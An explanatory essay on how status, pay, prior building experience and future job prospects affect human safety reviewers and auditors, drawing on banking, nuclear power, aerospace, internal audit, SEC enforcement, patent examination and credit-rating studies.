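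The evidence is weaker for the risk officer's status alone. In their *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. Higher relative pay was marginally linked to lower tail risk across companies, but had no statistically significant link within the same company over time. The two estimates were almost the same size, but the second was less certain, so the data do not rule out an effect. During the crisis, having a better-paid risk officer was associated mainly with higher profits, while better board oversight was associated mainly with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans.

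The pay figures are also rough. Companies had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in about a fifth of the yearly observations. For most of the others, the researchers assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. They argued that this assumption made a link harder to find.

### Influence without rank

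Most industrial safety staff rank far below a chief risk officer. In *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (2017), Provan, Dekker and Rae reviewed research on the work of safety professionals and concluded that these staff deal with colleagues through authority, influence, alliances and challenge. The three researchers then interviewed safety professionals in the energy industry for *Benefactor or burden* (2018). The interviewees thought relationships mattered more than authority, and interpersonal skills more than technical ones, according to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's research review, *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026).

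Although safety staff can apparently manage without power, this may not count against the status loop. The interviewees could cite a law or a company policy to make a manager act, but they believed that doing so would damage the relationship and reduce their influence later. In a podcast about the study, Rae and Provan discussed how safety professionals value belonging but also need authority for part of their job.

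Low status could increase the risk of capture, because it makes a safety reviewer more dependent on the goodwill of the people she reviews. She risks losing that goodwill each time she objects, so she may save her objections for the worst hazards, which is sometimes wise, or gradually stop noticing the others.

Some safety staff become skilled at influencing colleagues without rank. The Safety and Health Innovation Network describes a study by Daudigeos of a large French construction company, where safety staff built relationships with senior colleagues to gain access to decisions about purchasing and design. They might make a financial argument to one manager and a legal argument to another, and they controlled the flow of information about accidents. These methods are resourceful, but they take time that a reviewer with more authority could spend examining the work.

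There is some evidence that low status makes safety work less effective. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), Provan, Rae and Dekker found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety. These professionals had more difficulty changing physical conditions, and line managers' objectives took priority over their own.

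Most of this research concerns what people do and believe, so it provides little evidence on whether influence prevents accidents. A 2014 review by INSHPO, an international network of safety practitioners' organisations, found two construction studies that linked qualified in-house safety professionals to fewer deaths and injuries. The reviewers thought that such professionals are less useful when they lack power. But a construction firm that hires a well-qualified safety officer probably takes other precautions too, and these may explain the link. The same problem arises with cautious banks.

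### Does prestige attract the wrong people?

Higher status could make safety reviewers worse, because an engineer who takes a safety job as a step towards running a programme has a reason to avoid findings that would delay a programme. The safety professionals in *Benefactor or burden*, by contrast, saw their work as a calling. Careerists have no reason to apply for a job with little prestige, and some of the people who take it anyway will care a great deal about safety.

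The MIT simulation could hardly have revealed this problem. The main variables that Dulac and colleagues listed for the authority included its ability to attract respected leaders, but not what those leaders hoped to do next. In the model, more prestige brought in better engineers, and there was no obvious way to represent those engineers also being more timid as reviewers.

The objection is serious, but keeping safety work unattractive would be a poor response. A dedicated reviewer who cannot follow the builders' calculations will miss faults that an ambitious reviewer who can follow them might notice. Changing what ambitious people have to do to succeed is probably better.

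How status affects safety work depends on whose opinion determines a reviewer's status. If it is the builders' opinion, she can raise her status by being easy to work with. But if her status depends on a director who wants to hear about problems, finding a bad weld may be the best thing she can do for her career. The field offices at Naval Reactors come close to this second arrangement.

### Pay, rank, vetoes and promotion

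Pay helps an organisation hire and keep good reviewers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen to them. The banking data do not show that a highly paid risk officer reduces risk, partly because pay served as a proxy for the officer's power. At a minimum, a development engineer who transfers to a safety group should not take a pay cut.

Rank gets a reviewer into the meetings where managers make decisions. Brian Leach, then Citigroup's chief risk officer, told Treasury & Risk that colleagues expected him to take part in the chief executive's key decisions, whereas a decade earlier a risk executive often wasn't in the room. The deputies at the Pentagon's test office lost this kind of standing in 2025.

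A title alone helps much less. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, 40% of companies had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them had one by 2008, in the middle of the worst banking crisis for decades. US rules now require large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025). The second reporting line lets the officer take a warning to the board if the chief executive doesn't want to hear it.

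In their 2007 report, Dulac and colleagues simulated the development of a new spacecraft, raising and lowering the safety staff's power and status by 50%. More power and status made the simulated spacecraft much safer, though development cost slightly more and took slightly longer. When safety staff were weak, managers could accept a design fault and ask the crew to work around it, which the group called a "relief valve". Strong safety staff prevented this. But the group changed power and status together, so a manager cannot tell from the result which of them to increase.

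A veto is also only useful if reviewers have the time and evidence to justify a refusal. The risks the 2005 team listed included rejecting safe designs and taking too long to decide, either of which could lose the authority its support. The warrant holders in the collapsed runs still had the formal power to refuse waivers, but they had too much work and too little credibility to use it.

The prospect of later promotion is probably the strongest attraction for ambitious engineers and also the easiest to misuse. The 2007 report suggested rotating technical leaders and "rising stars" into safety roles. In the simulation, putting respected leaders in these roles greatly improved safety with little effect on cost or schedule. But the simulated leaders had more skill as well as more status, and the simulation did not cover what would happen when a rising star wanted to return to development. Like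 the valve engineer, she might then need the manager whose work she had reviewed to give her her next job.

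## Must a good reviewer have built the thing under review?

A reviewer doesn't need to have built the system under review, but a review team usually needs someone who has built or run something similar. Such a person knows things that are hard to learn from documents. But much of reviewing is a separate skill, and an excellent designer may be bad at it.

### Three kinds of knowledge

A valve reviewer needs to know how the valve works, including how hot the seal gets and what happens if it cracks. She also needs to know how the builders make decisions, including which tests they cut short when a deadline is close. And she needs to know how to find faults, including which records to ask for, how many trials a test requires, and how to recognize an empty explanation that sounds plausible.

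Building is the main way engineers learn how a system works and how its builders behave under pressure, but they learn to find faults mainly by reviewing. A certifier who has assessed two hundred shutdown systems may have seen dozens of ways for a pressure sensor to fail, while the designer of one system may have seen two. The designer has also spent years trying to make things work, which is a different habit from looking for ways they could fail.

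The two roles overlap, since good designers test their own work and a reviewer can learn a lot by taking a valve apart. But skill at finding faults only partly transfers to an unfamiliar technology, as the Pentagon's test office found after its staff cuts. US nuclear plants had a related problem after 1979, when engineers with plenty of theory but little operating experience began advising plant operators.

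### The shift technical advisor

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after its operators misunderstood a loss of cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required every nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer to help the shift supervisor work out what was going wrong. The advisor was not supposed to touch the controls or give orders. Many advisors had to judge a job they had hardly done. A reviewer who has never built anything is in the same position, although the operators whom the advisors judged run reactors rather than build them.

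The Navy already had a version of this arrangement with more experienced people. Wegner (1980) pointed out in *Power Plant Staffing* that the officer in charge of a ship's reactor could call on the captain, the executive officer or the engineer officer, who usually had years of nuclear experience and were seconds away. At a civilian plant, the senior operator on duty might be the only one on the site and could get immediate help only by telephone.

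The civilian version soon had difficulties. The NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981) criticized plants for not routinely consulting advisors about possible safety problems, and many of them for not properly defining the job.

At workshops in Chicago and Boston soon afterwards, 47 people from nuclear utilities, most of them operators and shift supervisors, discussed the advisors with researchers working for the NRC. McGuire, Walsh and Boegel report in *The Operator Feedback Workshop* that participants liked the idea of engineering help but thought most advisors had too little operating experience to provide it. The Boston groups went through 19 recent disturbances at their plants. One advisor had solved a computer problem, another had diagnosed the fault correctly, and two had helped by reading the procedures. Another had misread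 the indicators and given bad advice. In most of the other cases, the advisors just watched, or read instruments when an operator asked.

The operators were not neutral judges of newcomers who had degrees and were there to advise them. The only advisor at the workshop gave a more favourable account, describing three cases in which advisors had helped. Another participant suggested not sending advisors to such workshops. But the operators' complaint about lack of experience extended beyond advisors. The Chicago group also said that very few of the examiners who licensed operators had held a licence or worked at a plant. One suggestion was an examining board that included senior operators from a similar plant.

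*Simulator experiments* (1984) gives the operators some support. Sixteen two-person crews each dealt with four simulated emergencies, and half of the crews had an advisor. The advisors made no significant difference to the crews' overall performance. But with only eight crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also scored crews on how well they followed the correct procedures for emergencies that plants expect, but an advisor should matter most when the procedures don't fit.

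### A job with no obvious next step

The advisor's job did not appeal to the people who might have done it best. Most advisors had no authority in the control room. An operator in Chicago said that the advisors at one plant did five to ten minutes' work a day. The Chicago operators saw the job as a good way for a young engineer to join a utility and then move to its engineering department. An engineer who did that would leave just as she was learning how the plant behaved, and a new graduate would replace her.

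Operators wanted advisors to come from control room jobs instead. The degree requirement made this difficult, because only 10 of the 32 participants in Boston had graduated from college. Pride and pay were also obstacles. The Chicago group asked how a plant could persuade a supervisor to give up full authority for an advisory job that had none, and suggested offering more money, less paperwork and fewer shifts.

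Another solution was to give a supervisor or senior operator extra engineering training and let one person do both jobs. In *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, supported giving plants this option. It did so partly in the hope that jobs requiring higher qualifications would carry more status and attract better people. But the committee was divided about what should happen in the long run.

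David Ward, its acting chairman, wanted to abolish the separate advisor eventually. He thought the supervisor should have the engineering ability as well as the authority, and that a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. Jesse Ebersole opposed merging the jobs. He admitted that some "green" advisors could do more harm than good, but he thought a crew needed someone with a different point of view. For example, he believed a third person in the cockpit would have prevented an accident in which an airliner hit a bridge in Washington.

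The NRC (1984) replied that the crash's lead investigator disagreed with Ebersole about the third crew member. It conceded that someone who did both jobs would find it harder to keep a separate perspective, but argued that this person would combine engineering knowledge with operating experience and that the crew would listen more readily. The NRC adopted the policy in 1985, allowing plants to keep a separate advisor or combine the roles.

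The NRC had good reason to think that experience would make the advice better and more welcome. But an operator with an engineering degree still has to open valves and supervise people, and may be too busy to notice that the whole crew has misunderstood the accident. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes later concern that other duties could distract advisors during emergencies, but the agency decided it didn't have enough evidence to justify new requirements.

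### Where the advisor sits

Bley's *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor* describes a 2020 study at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, that examined a shift technical advisor's location separately from the advisor's knowledge. The advisor sat at the supervisor's desk, at the next desk, or in another room with a set of displays. The researchers saw groupthink, in which a group settles on one view and overlooks evidence against it, when the advisor sat at either desk, but not when the advisor was in another room.

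The crews preferred having the advisor with them. Supervisors tended to use a nearby advisor as an extra operator, which helped but left nobody detached from the work. NRC staff thought the result unimportant because the groupthink had done no harm in the experiment. Bley said the lack of harm was luck, and compared the staff's argument to NASA's belief that a partly eroded booster seal was safe because it had not yet failed.

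Bley had seen something similar in the nuclear Navy. Senior officers who watched an emergency without taking part often gave the operators a hint that helped them end it, but when those officers took over, the response often went badly. Their view was useful because they were not busy running the plant. Inexperience can't explain it, since they had relevant experience.

Bley also described the kinds of surprise that recur in serious nuclear incidents, such as old faults that nobody had noticed, misleading instruments, and events that resemble a training exercise but differ from it. At the Robinson nuclear plant in 2010, operators failed to recognise that the reactor was cooling too fast after a fire. They blamed their simulator training, which had covered a similar-looking event. An operator might see one such emergency in a career, but Bley had studied many incident reports and could recognise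 patterns he would not have learned in any single control room.

He did not think every plant needed an advisor. He agreed that a plant designed by the company NuScale could do without one, because its operators could shut down a troubled reactor and leave it to cool without pumps. The case for an independent observer is stronger when the people doing the work have no such simple way to make the system safe.

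### Borrowed evaluators in the nuclear industry

The US nuclear industry has another way of getting experienced people to judge plants they don't run. After Three Mile Island it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates its members' plants and borrows some of its staff from those members. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this self-regulation through peer review. The member companies oversee INPO, but they have given it authority to press them to improve.

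Suppose a utility lends INPO a maintenance supervisor. She joins a team that evaluates another company's plant, where she can tell which tedious jobs a crew might be tempted to skip, because her own crew has been tempted to skip them. Permanent colleagues can provide experience she lacks, such as comparing many plants. When the loan ends, she takes home any good ideas she has seen. Until then, her employer has to manage without her, so each utility has some reason to keep its best people and hope the others will send theirs.

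The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, thinks INPO's evaluators were much better than the government's because they were experienced plant operators who knew where to look. But INPO also had other advantages. He writes that a plant outside INPO would have found it almost impossible to get insurance, and federal law made plant owners share the cost of a serious accident. An evaluator's employer could therefore lose money if she missed a dangerous fault at a competitor's plant.

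This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but they also have a reason to be lenient. Like the Navy's borrowed submarine auditors, they may later have their own workplaces judged by the people they criticise. The Navy's auditors are backed by a government office, whereas INPO had no legal authority over utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted.

Outsiders can't easily check for leniency because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. In the 1990s Public Citizen, a campaign group, obtained INPO findings from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public reports. The NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO identified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, though the newspaper couldn't confirm that the documents were authentic. The group had reviewed 56 INPO reports and evaluations and accused the NRC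 of shielding them from public scrutiny, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

Public Citizen meant this comparison as an attack on the NRC, but it is also evidence against the charge that INPO's evaluators were lenient. If the documents were real, the evaluators had recorded many faults at other companies' plants, at least in private. An NRC spokesman said INPO's inspections went further than the NRC's, so a longer list of faults does not prove that INPO's evaluators were better at finding the dangerous ones.

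Confidentiality may partly explain this candour, since a plant manager has less to fear from an honest conversation if it won't appear in a newspaper. But secrecy also means the public can't tell whether the plant fixed the faults, or whether companies that evaluate each other write gentler reports. Members of Congress worried that the NRC might treat INPO's work as a substitute for its own, and in 1990 they asked GAO to investigate.

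Peer review probably works best in addition to government inspection. When the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman wanted that body to work alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### Permanent reviewers at the Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation, founded in 1960, relies on permanent reviewers to check launches for the US Air Force. By 2003, about 70% of its technical staff had a master's degree or a doctorate. The corporation doesn't manufacture the rockets, but its engineers help the Air Force plan and design its launch systems, and they run their own tests and analyses.

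Engineers at Aerospace keep up much of the knowledge they would otherwise get by building. If a contractor says that a valve will survive the vibration of launch, an Aerospace engineer can calculate the stresses herself. She may also have seen a similar valve fail on another company's rocket, which the contractor's engineers might not know about. She is less likely to know that the contractor's test team was short of people last month, unless she spends time in its factory.

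The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credited Aerospace's reviews with reducing engineering errors and so keeping the failure rate to 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. If the reviews caused the whole difference, they would have prevented about four out of five failures.

But the comparison can't show that. New rocket designs usually fail more often than ones that have flown many times, so if the commercial group contained more new rockets, it would have had more failures even with identical reviewers. The Air Force may also have spent more on testing and spare parts, because a lost military satellite can be very hard to replace.

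Customers also differ. A company that loses revenue every month its satellite sits on the ground might accept a risk the Air Force would not, especially if it has insurance. An organisation willing to pay for thousands of independent engineers probably spends money on reliability in other ways too. The same problem arises with banks, because those that employ powerful risk officers may already be more cautious.

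The number of launches also matters, and the board did not give it with the percentages. One failure in 34 launches and six in 41, for example, would produce these rates. With numbers that small, a gap at least this large in Aerospace's favour would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the two groups were equally reliable. Larger numbers would make chance a less likely explanation, but the groups would still differ in their rockets and customers.

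A better study would compare launches of the same model of rocket, for similar customers, with and without Aerospace's review. Even that would not settle how to staff a review, because Aerospace's engineers had laboratories and freedom from schedule pressure as well as long careers. But the example shows that people who don't manufacture rockets can review them in great technical depth if someone pays for the equipment and gives them the data.

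### How quickly does building knowledge go out of date?

There seems to be no good measurement of how long an engineer's building experience stays current, and the answer must depend on the technology and on what the engineer knows. Metal cracks the same way it did forty years ago. An engineer's knowledge of a particular valve stays accurate until someone changes the valve, which may take decades. Her knowledge of the people who build it will go out of date much sooner. After a few years the team may have a new manager and a new supplier, and it may now do its best work on the test she remembers as rushed.

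Even people who work with a system every day can fall behind. McGuire and colleagues recorded that operators at the Chicago workshop complained that their plants kept changing and the drawings might not be current. Some in Boston said their regular requalification covered so much new material that they struggled to remember the basics. Most software changes faster than nuclear plants do, so a programmer who moves into full-time reviewing could lose touch with current methods within a year or two.

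A reviewer may not need to have spent many years building things. The 1984 simulator study also compared crews whose leaders had been senior operators for two to nine years with crews whose leaders had held the job for 17 months or less. The two groups did not differ significantly on four of the five measures, and the crews with newer leaders tended to finish tasks faster. This small study of emergency procedures is weak evidence about designers, but it suggests that people may learn much more in their first few years of practical work than in the next few.

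An organisation could look at what has changed since a reviewer last built something, rather than how many years have passed. A reviewer who left a team two years ago may need to spend time with it again if the team has since replaced its design software, its main supplier and half its engineers. If the team still makes the same valve on the same machines, someone who left ten years ago may be nearly as useful as a current member.

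### Which tasks need a recent builder?

A recent builder is most useful for finding out how people really did the work. Suppose a team recorded finishing a three-week test in nine days. A career reviewer may see that the paperwork is complete, while someone who has run the test knows that the oven alone takes a week to reach a steady temperature. Recent builders are also good at suggesting realistic repairs and judging technology too new for anyone to have reviewed often.

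Experienced reviewers are better than designers at deciding how much evidence is enough, tracing a part's history through thousands of records, and comparing a design with past failures elsewhere. They also have practice rejecting poor answers from confident experts, which may be hard for a designer who has only ever had their own work reviewed. For a mature technology such as relief valves, an experienced reviewer could do most of the review and ask a builder about the rest.

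The final judgement on a new or unusual design needs experience in both reviewing and building, but it can come from two people. A permanent reviewer could lead, with help from an engineer who recently built something similar for another team. She would recognise the usual shortcuts and, because the design isn't hers, would have none of her own to defend.

The valve engineer could then be a witness in the review instead of leading it. She would explain why she changed the seal and what happened during the hurried test, and someone else would decide whether the valve was safe. But she might still leave out something embarrassing, particularly if her old manager would read her account. The reviewers would need to know enough about valves to ask her about the seal, and have enough interviewing experience to notice if she avoided the question.

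## Do reviewers go easier on people they may later work for?

Studies of auditors, patent examiners and credit analysts suggest that some reviewers go easier on people they may later work for, but also that the hope of a better job can make reviewers work harder. The valve engineer will soon need work from the manager whose valve she is judging. No one seems to have measured well what engineers do in her position, so the best evidence comes from offices where people make many similar judgements and then change jobs. Internal audit is the closest parallel, because auditors work for the same company as the managers they audit.

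### General Electric's audit staff

Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's accounts and controls, such as a rule that two people must sign for a large payment. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2009 report which found that most Fortune 500 companies systematically moved internal auditors into operational management.

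The best-known scheme was General Electric's Corporate Audit Staff, which sent young finance employees around the world to look for waste and review controls in one division after another. It took 200 to 300 recruits a year and lasted five years, and only about 2% of them finished, according to HR Dive. Yet 80% of the company's top finance chiefs had graduated from it, and recruits who dropped out could ask thousands of former auditors for help finding their next job in the company.

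Few reviewing jobs have had such high status. But a recruit might be checking a division's accounts while hoping to work for its finance chief, who was quite possibly a former auditor.

Chambers (2020), in *Is GE's Rotational Audit Announcement Good News or Bad?*, recalled studying GE's scheme in the 1990s, when he was reorganising the US Army's internal audits. He admired it but found that civil service rules were too rigid for the Army to copy it. By the early 2000s, companies such as Home Depot and Chrysler had similar schemes. Critics complained that an audit department would struggle to build up knowledge of the company's risks if all its staff rotated. Chambers, who became president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, preferred to have most auditors rotate and a core stay. He thought this also suited the careers of those who stayed, because a steady supply of beginners needs supervisors.

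General Electric announced the end of the programme in November 2020. It moved leadership training into its business divisions and set up a separate audit team. The change was part of a cost-cutting drive by chief executive Larry Culp, according to PYMNTS's *GE To End Rotational Staff Audit Program*, and a spokeswoman said future leaders needed more "operational depth and domain expertise". The company did not say that its auditors had been lenient. A month later it agreed to pay $200 million to settle government charges of accounting violations in its power and insurance businesses (Brasseur, 2020). The settlement does not by itself show that rotating auditors had missed anything.

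The company, now called GE Aerospace, still mixes the two approaches. Trainees on its *Financial Management Program* can spend one of their four six-month rotations in internal audit. Its April 2026 advertisement, *Staff Auditor 2-1*, emphasised deep audit expertise but also promised to develop talent for jobs outside the department. This is close to the mix Chambers wanted.

### What rotation does to the accounts

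Christ and colleagues studied whether rotation affects financial reporting quality, roughly how faithfully a company's published accounts describe its business. Booking a sale before the customer has agreed to buy, for example, lowers reporting quality. They first interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairmen of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts. They then used company records to test what the interviews had suggested.

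Companies that rotated their internal auditors had lower reporting quality than companies that did not. The gap was statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The gap could still be large or small in practice.

Three controls reduced the harm: consistent leadership or supervision of the audit department, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. Suppose an auditor two years out of university checks a factory's stock figures. A head of audit who has run the department for ten years may remember that this factory once counted the same pallets twice, and send her back to check for that. The audit committee can ask why her report hardly mentions stock. A manager can tell her which records are worth reading.

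Inexperience was probably part of the reason rotating auditors did worse, because direction from management helped. If they did worse only because they wanted to please managers, more direction should have made little difference or even done harm. Rules about auditors' next jobs would not fix inexperience, but a core of permanent staff might.

Companies also choose whether to rotate their auditors, so the comparison cannot fully exclude other explanations. For example, a fast-growing firm might need many new managers and train them in internal audit, while its growth also makes its accounts untidy.

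### Career auditors and future managers

Experiments reduce this problem because the researchers choose which auditors imagine a future in management. In *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised when the internal audit function*..., Rose, Rose and Norman (2013) gave 74 internal auditors a case in which managers wanted an aggressive policy on when to count sales as income. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers.

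Giving the audit committee more power made the auditors even less objective. This seems to conflict with the company records, where committee oversight helped. Perhaps auditors are less strict when they think a strong committee will catch whatever they let through. A real committee can also question an auditor about her report, which a committee described in a written case cannot do.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018, *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground...*) asked 79 experienced internal auditors to assess a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. When the audit department was a training ground for managers, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk assessments closer to management's preference than those who reported to the committee. When it was not a training ground, the reporting line made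 no significant difference to their risk assessments.

In their final recommendations, auditors in a training ground were more favorable to management's plan, as expected. But auditors who reported to the committee were also more favorable to the plan than those who reported to management, which the researchers had not predicted. Changing the reporting line therefore seems to be an unreliable remedy.

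A third experiment, reported in Chacko's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (2020), compared how career auditors and future managers in the United States and India assessed the risks of fraud and weak controls. Their judgements did not differ significantly, whether they reported to the chief financial officer or to the chair of the audit committee. Auditors may be more lenient with a manager about the timing of a sale than about signs of fraud, but the experiment was not designed to compare the two.

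In all three experiments the auditors responded to an invented case, and no real manager would remember their decisions. The results make it plausible that the prospect of promotion sways some judgements, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect at work.

### Why managers like rotating auditors

Managers seem to take more notice of auditors on their way into management. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 heads of internal audit for *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function...*, and the respondents thought senior managers were more likely to act on these auditors' recommendations. Two experiments, one with 147 executives and the other with 47 people recruited online, supported the survey. The main reason was that participants believed these auditors had more natural ability.

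This resembles the status loop at NASA, where people took a problem more seriously if managers gave it to someone they admired. It is a benefit, because a warning helps only if someone acts on it. But the executives judged the auditors' ability by their career track, so the executives' confidence does not show that the advice was better. Carcello and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research linked the practice to worse financial reporting and less efficient internal audits.

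In a 2014 survey of 78 Italian heads of internal audit, Sarens and Betti found that audit departments used as training grounds had more open and collaborative relationships with the people they audited. A manager may tell an auditor who is likely to become a colleague about a problem he would hide from a stranger. He may also get on well with the auditor because she asks fewer awkward questions. We can't tell which is happening from a survey of audit heads.

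### Two theories of the revolving door

The same question arises when a reviewer leaves for another organisation. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) sets out two rival answers. Under the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, reviewers go easy on possible employers to win their favour. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, they work harder and enforce the rules more strictly, because employers want to hire people who are good at the job.

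An employer could reasonably prefer either a lenient reviewer or a strict one, depending on the job. A refinery that wants someone to persuade inspectors might hire the friendliest inspector it has met. If it wants to find its own leaks before the next inspection, it would do better to hire the inspector who found the most leaks.

### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

deHaan and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC, 11% had left for other kinds of employer, and 31% had joined private law firms, which might defend companies against the SEC.

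The researchers measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive is risky for a lawyer's career because it antagonises influential people.

In cases with damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms won more than their colleagues did. The two groups did not differ in how often their cases involved criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who went to firms that specialised in fighting the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined firms with a middling amount of this work, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against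 the chief executive.

These lawyers were tough on companies and then went to work for firms that defend companies. They were not trying to impress firms that sue companies on behalf of investors. ProMarket reports that SEC lawyers do not move to those firms, even though the skills overlap and the pay can be excellent.

Talent rather than extra effort might explain this, because the best lawyers would win more and also get the best offers. The researchers adjusted for elite law degrees and experience at the SEC, which are rough measures of talent. The distinction matters for a ban on leaving, although the researchers argued that it matters little for policy because the lawyers who left were tough either way. If the SEC lawyers were working harder to earn a job offer, a ban would remove their reason to do so.

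Some evidence suggested favour-seeking. Among SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

A smaller dataset, with only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, covered movement in the other direction. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were not consistently softer or harder than the rest. This is some of the closest evidence on loyalty to a former side, which is also a concern when builders become reviewers.

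The study starts when the SEC files a civil case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do it much earlier, by not pursuing the company at all, and the SEC does not publish data on those decisions. The researchers tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop quietly, and found no extra leniency in the charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

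### Patent examiners

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found much stronger evidence of leniency at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and many examiners leave to join these firms. The examiner's and law firm's names both appear on the cover of the office's letters, so each knows who the other is.

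The office is a good place to study favouritism. It assigns applications within each technical speciality more or less at random, so an examiner cannot choose easy cases from a firm she likes. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' work, but they are busy and usually do so with little scrutiny.

The researchers linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The lower figures come from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for how generous each examiner was, and how successful each firm was, in general.

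The extra patents were apparently worse, which counts against the innocent explanation that examiners go to work for firms whose applications impressed them. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common, if rough, measure of an invention's importance. The examiners also seem to have demanded less narrowing of the claims, which define what a patent covers.

The leniency extended to firms that might have hired the examiner but did not. In the strictest comparison, examiners' grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They were also more lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not favour firms near their universities, so home-town loyalty is unlikely to be the cause.

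Examiners also favoured future employers more when job growth was strong. The gap averaged 16 percentage points in those years, compared with 7.4 points in years of weak growth. A simple liking for certain firms would not easily explain this difference.

Reviewers can be lenient without striking a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may want to avoid annoying somebody she is about to ask for a favour. The valve engineer has the same reason to be lenient.

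### What the next employer rewards

The findings on lawyers and examiners can both be true because the two studies made different comparisons. The SEC study mainly compared lawyers with their colleagues, whereas the patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms. A reviewer can be stricter than her colleagues in general and still go easy on one firm. The examiners may have done this, since the patents granted by those who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents.

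Research on credit ratings found both effects in one group of people. A rating agency such as Moody's judges how likely investors are to get their money back. The banks that put together and sell an investment want a high rating for it, and they often hire the agencies' analysts. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. She measured their accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected their ratings. A separate team at Moody's made the corrections, so the analysts could not protect their own records.

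Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank whose deals Moody's rated. The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. They became more accurate when banks were hiring more, or when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year left for banks. Kempf estimated that a one standard deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

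Optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, but general optimism did not help her career. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found a similar pattern. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but there was no sign that they inflated anyone else's. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

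Employers therefore seem to reward reviewers for skill in general, but for leniency when the work under review is their own. If the valve engineer hopes to join a different programme, that programme's manager gains nothing from a lenient review of the valve and may be looking for someone who finds faults. A reputation for finding faults may still help her if she hopes to return to her old manager, but a fault she finds in the valve would delay his programme.

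### Cooling-off periods and bans on return

A cooling-off period restricts what reviewers can do for a time after they leave. According to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not personally appear before the agency on behalf of his new law firm's clients for a year. He could still advise his colleagues behind the scenes.

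A rule like this stops a former official from using old friendships too openly. It does little about leniency before the official leaves, because the law firm can still offer the job and pay the official from the first day. To change a reviewer's incentives while she is reviewing, a rule has to delay or forbid the job itself.

Disclosure is a milder measure. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* reports that the Dodd-Frank Act requires rating agencies to tell the SEC when an analyst goes to work for a company he or she helped to rate. This imposes little burden, doesn't keep anyone out of a job, and lets others see which ratings they might want to check again.

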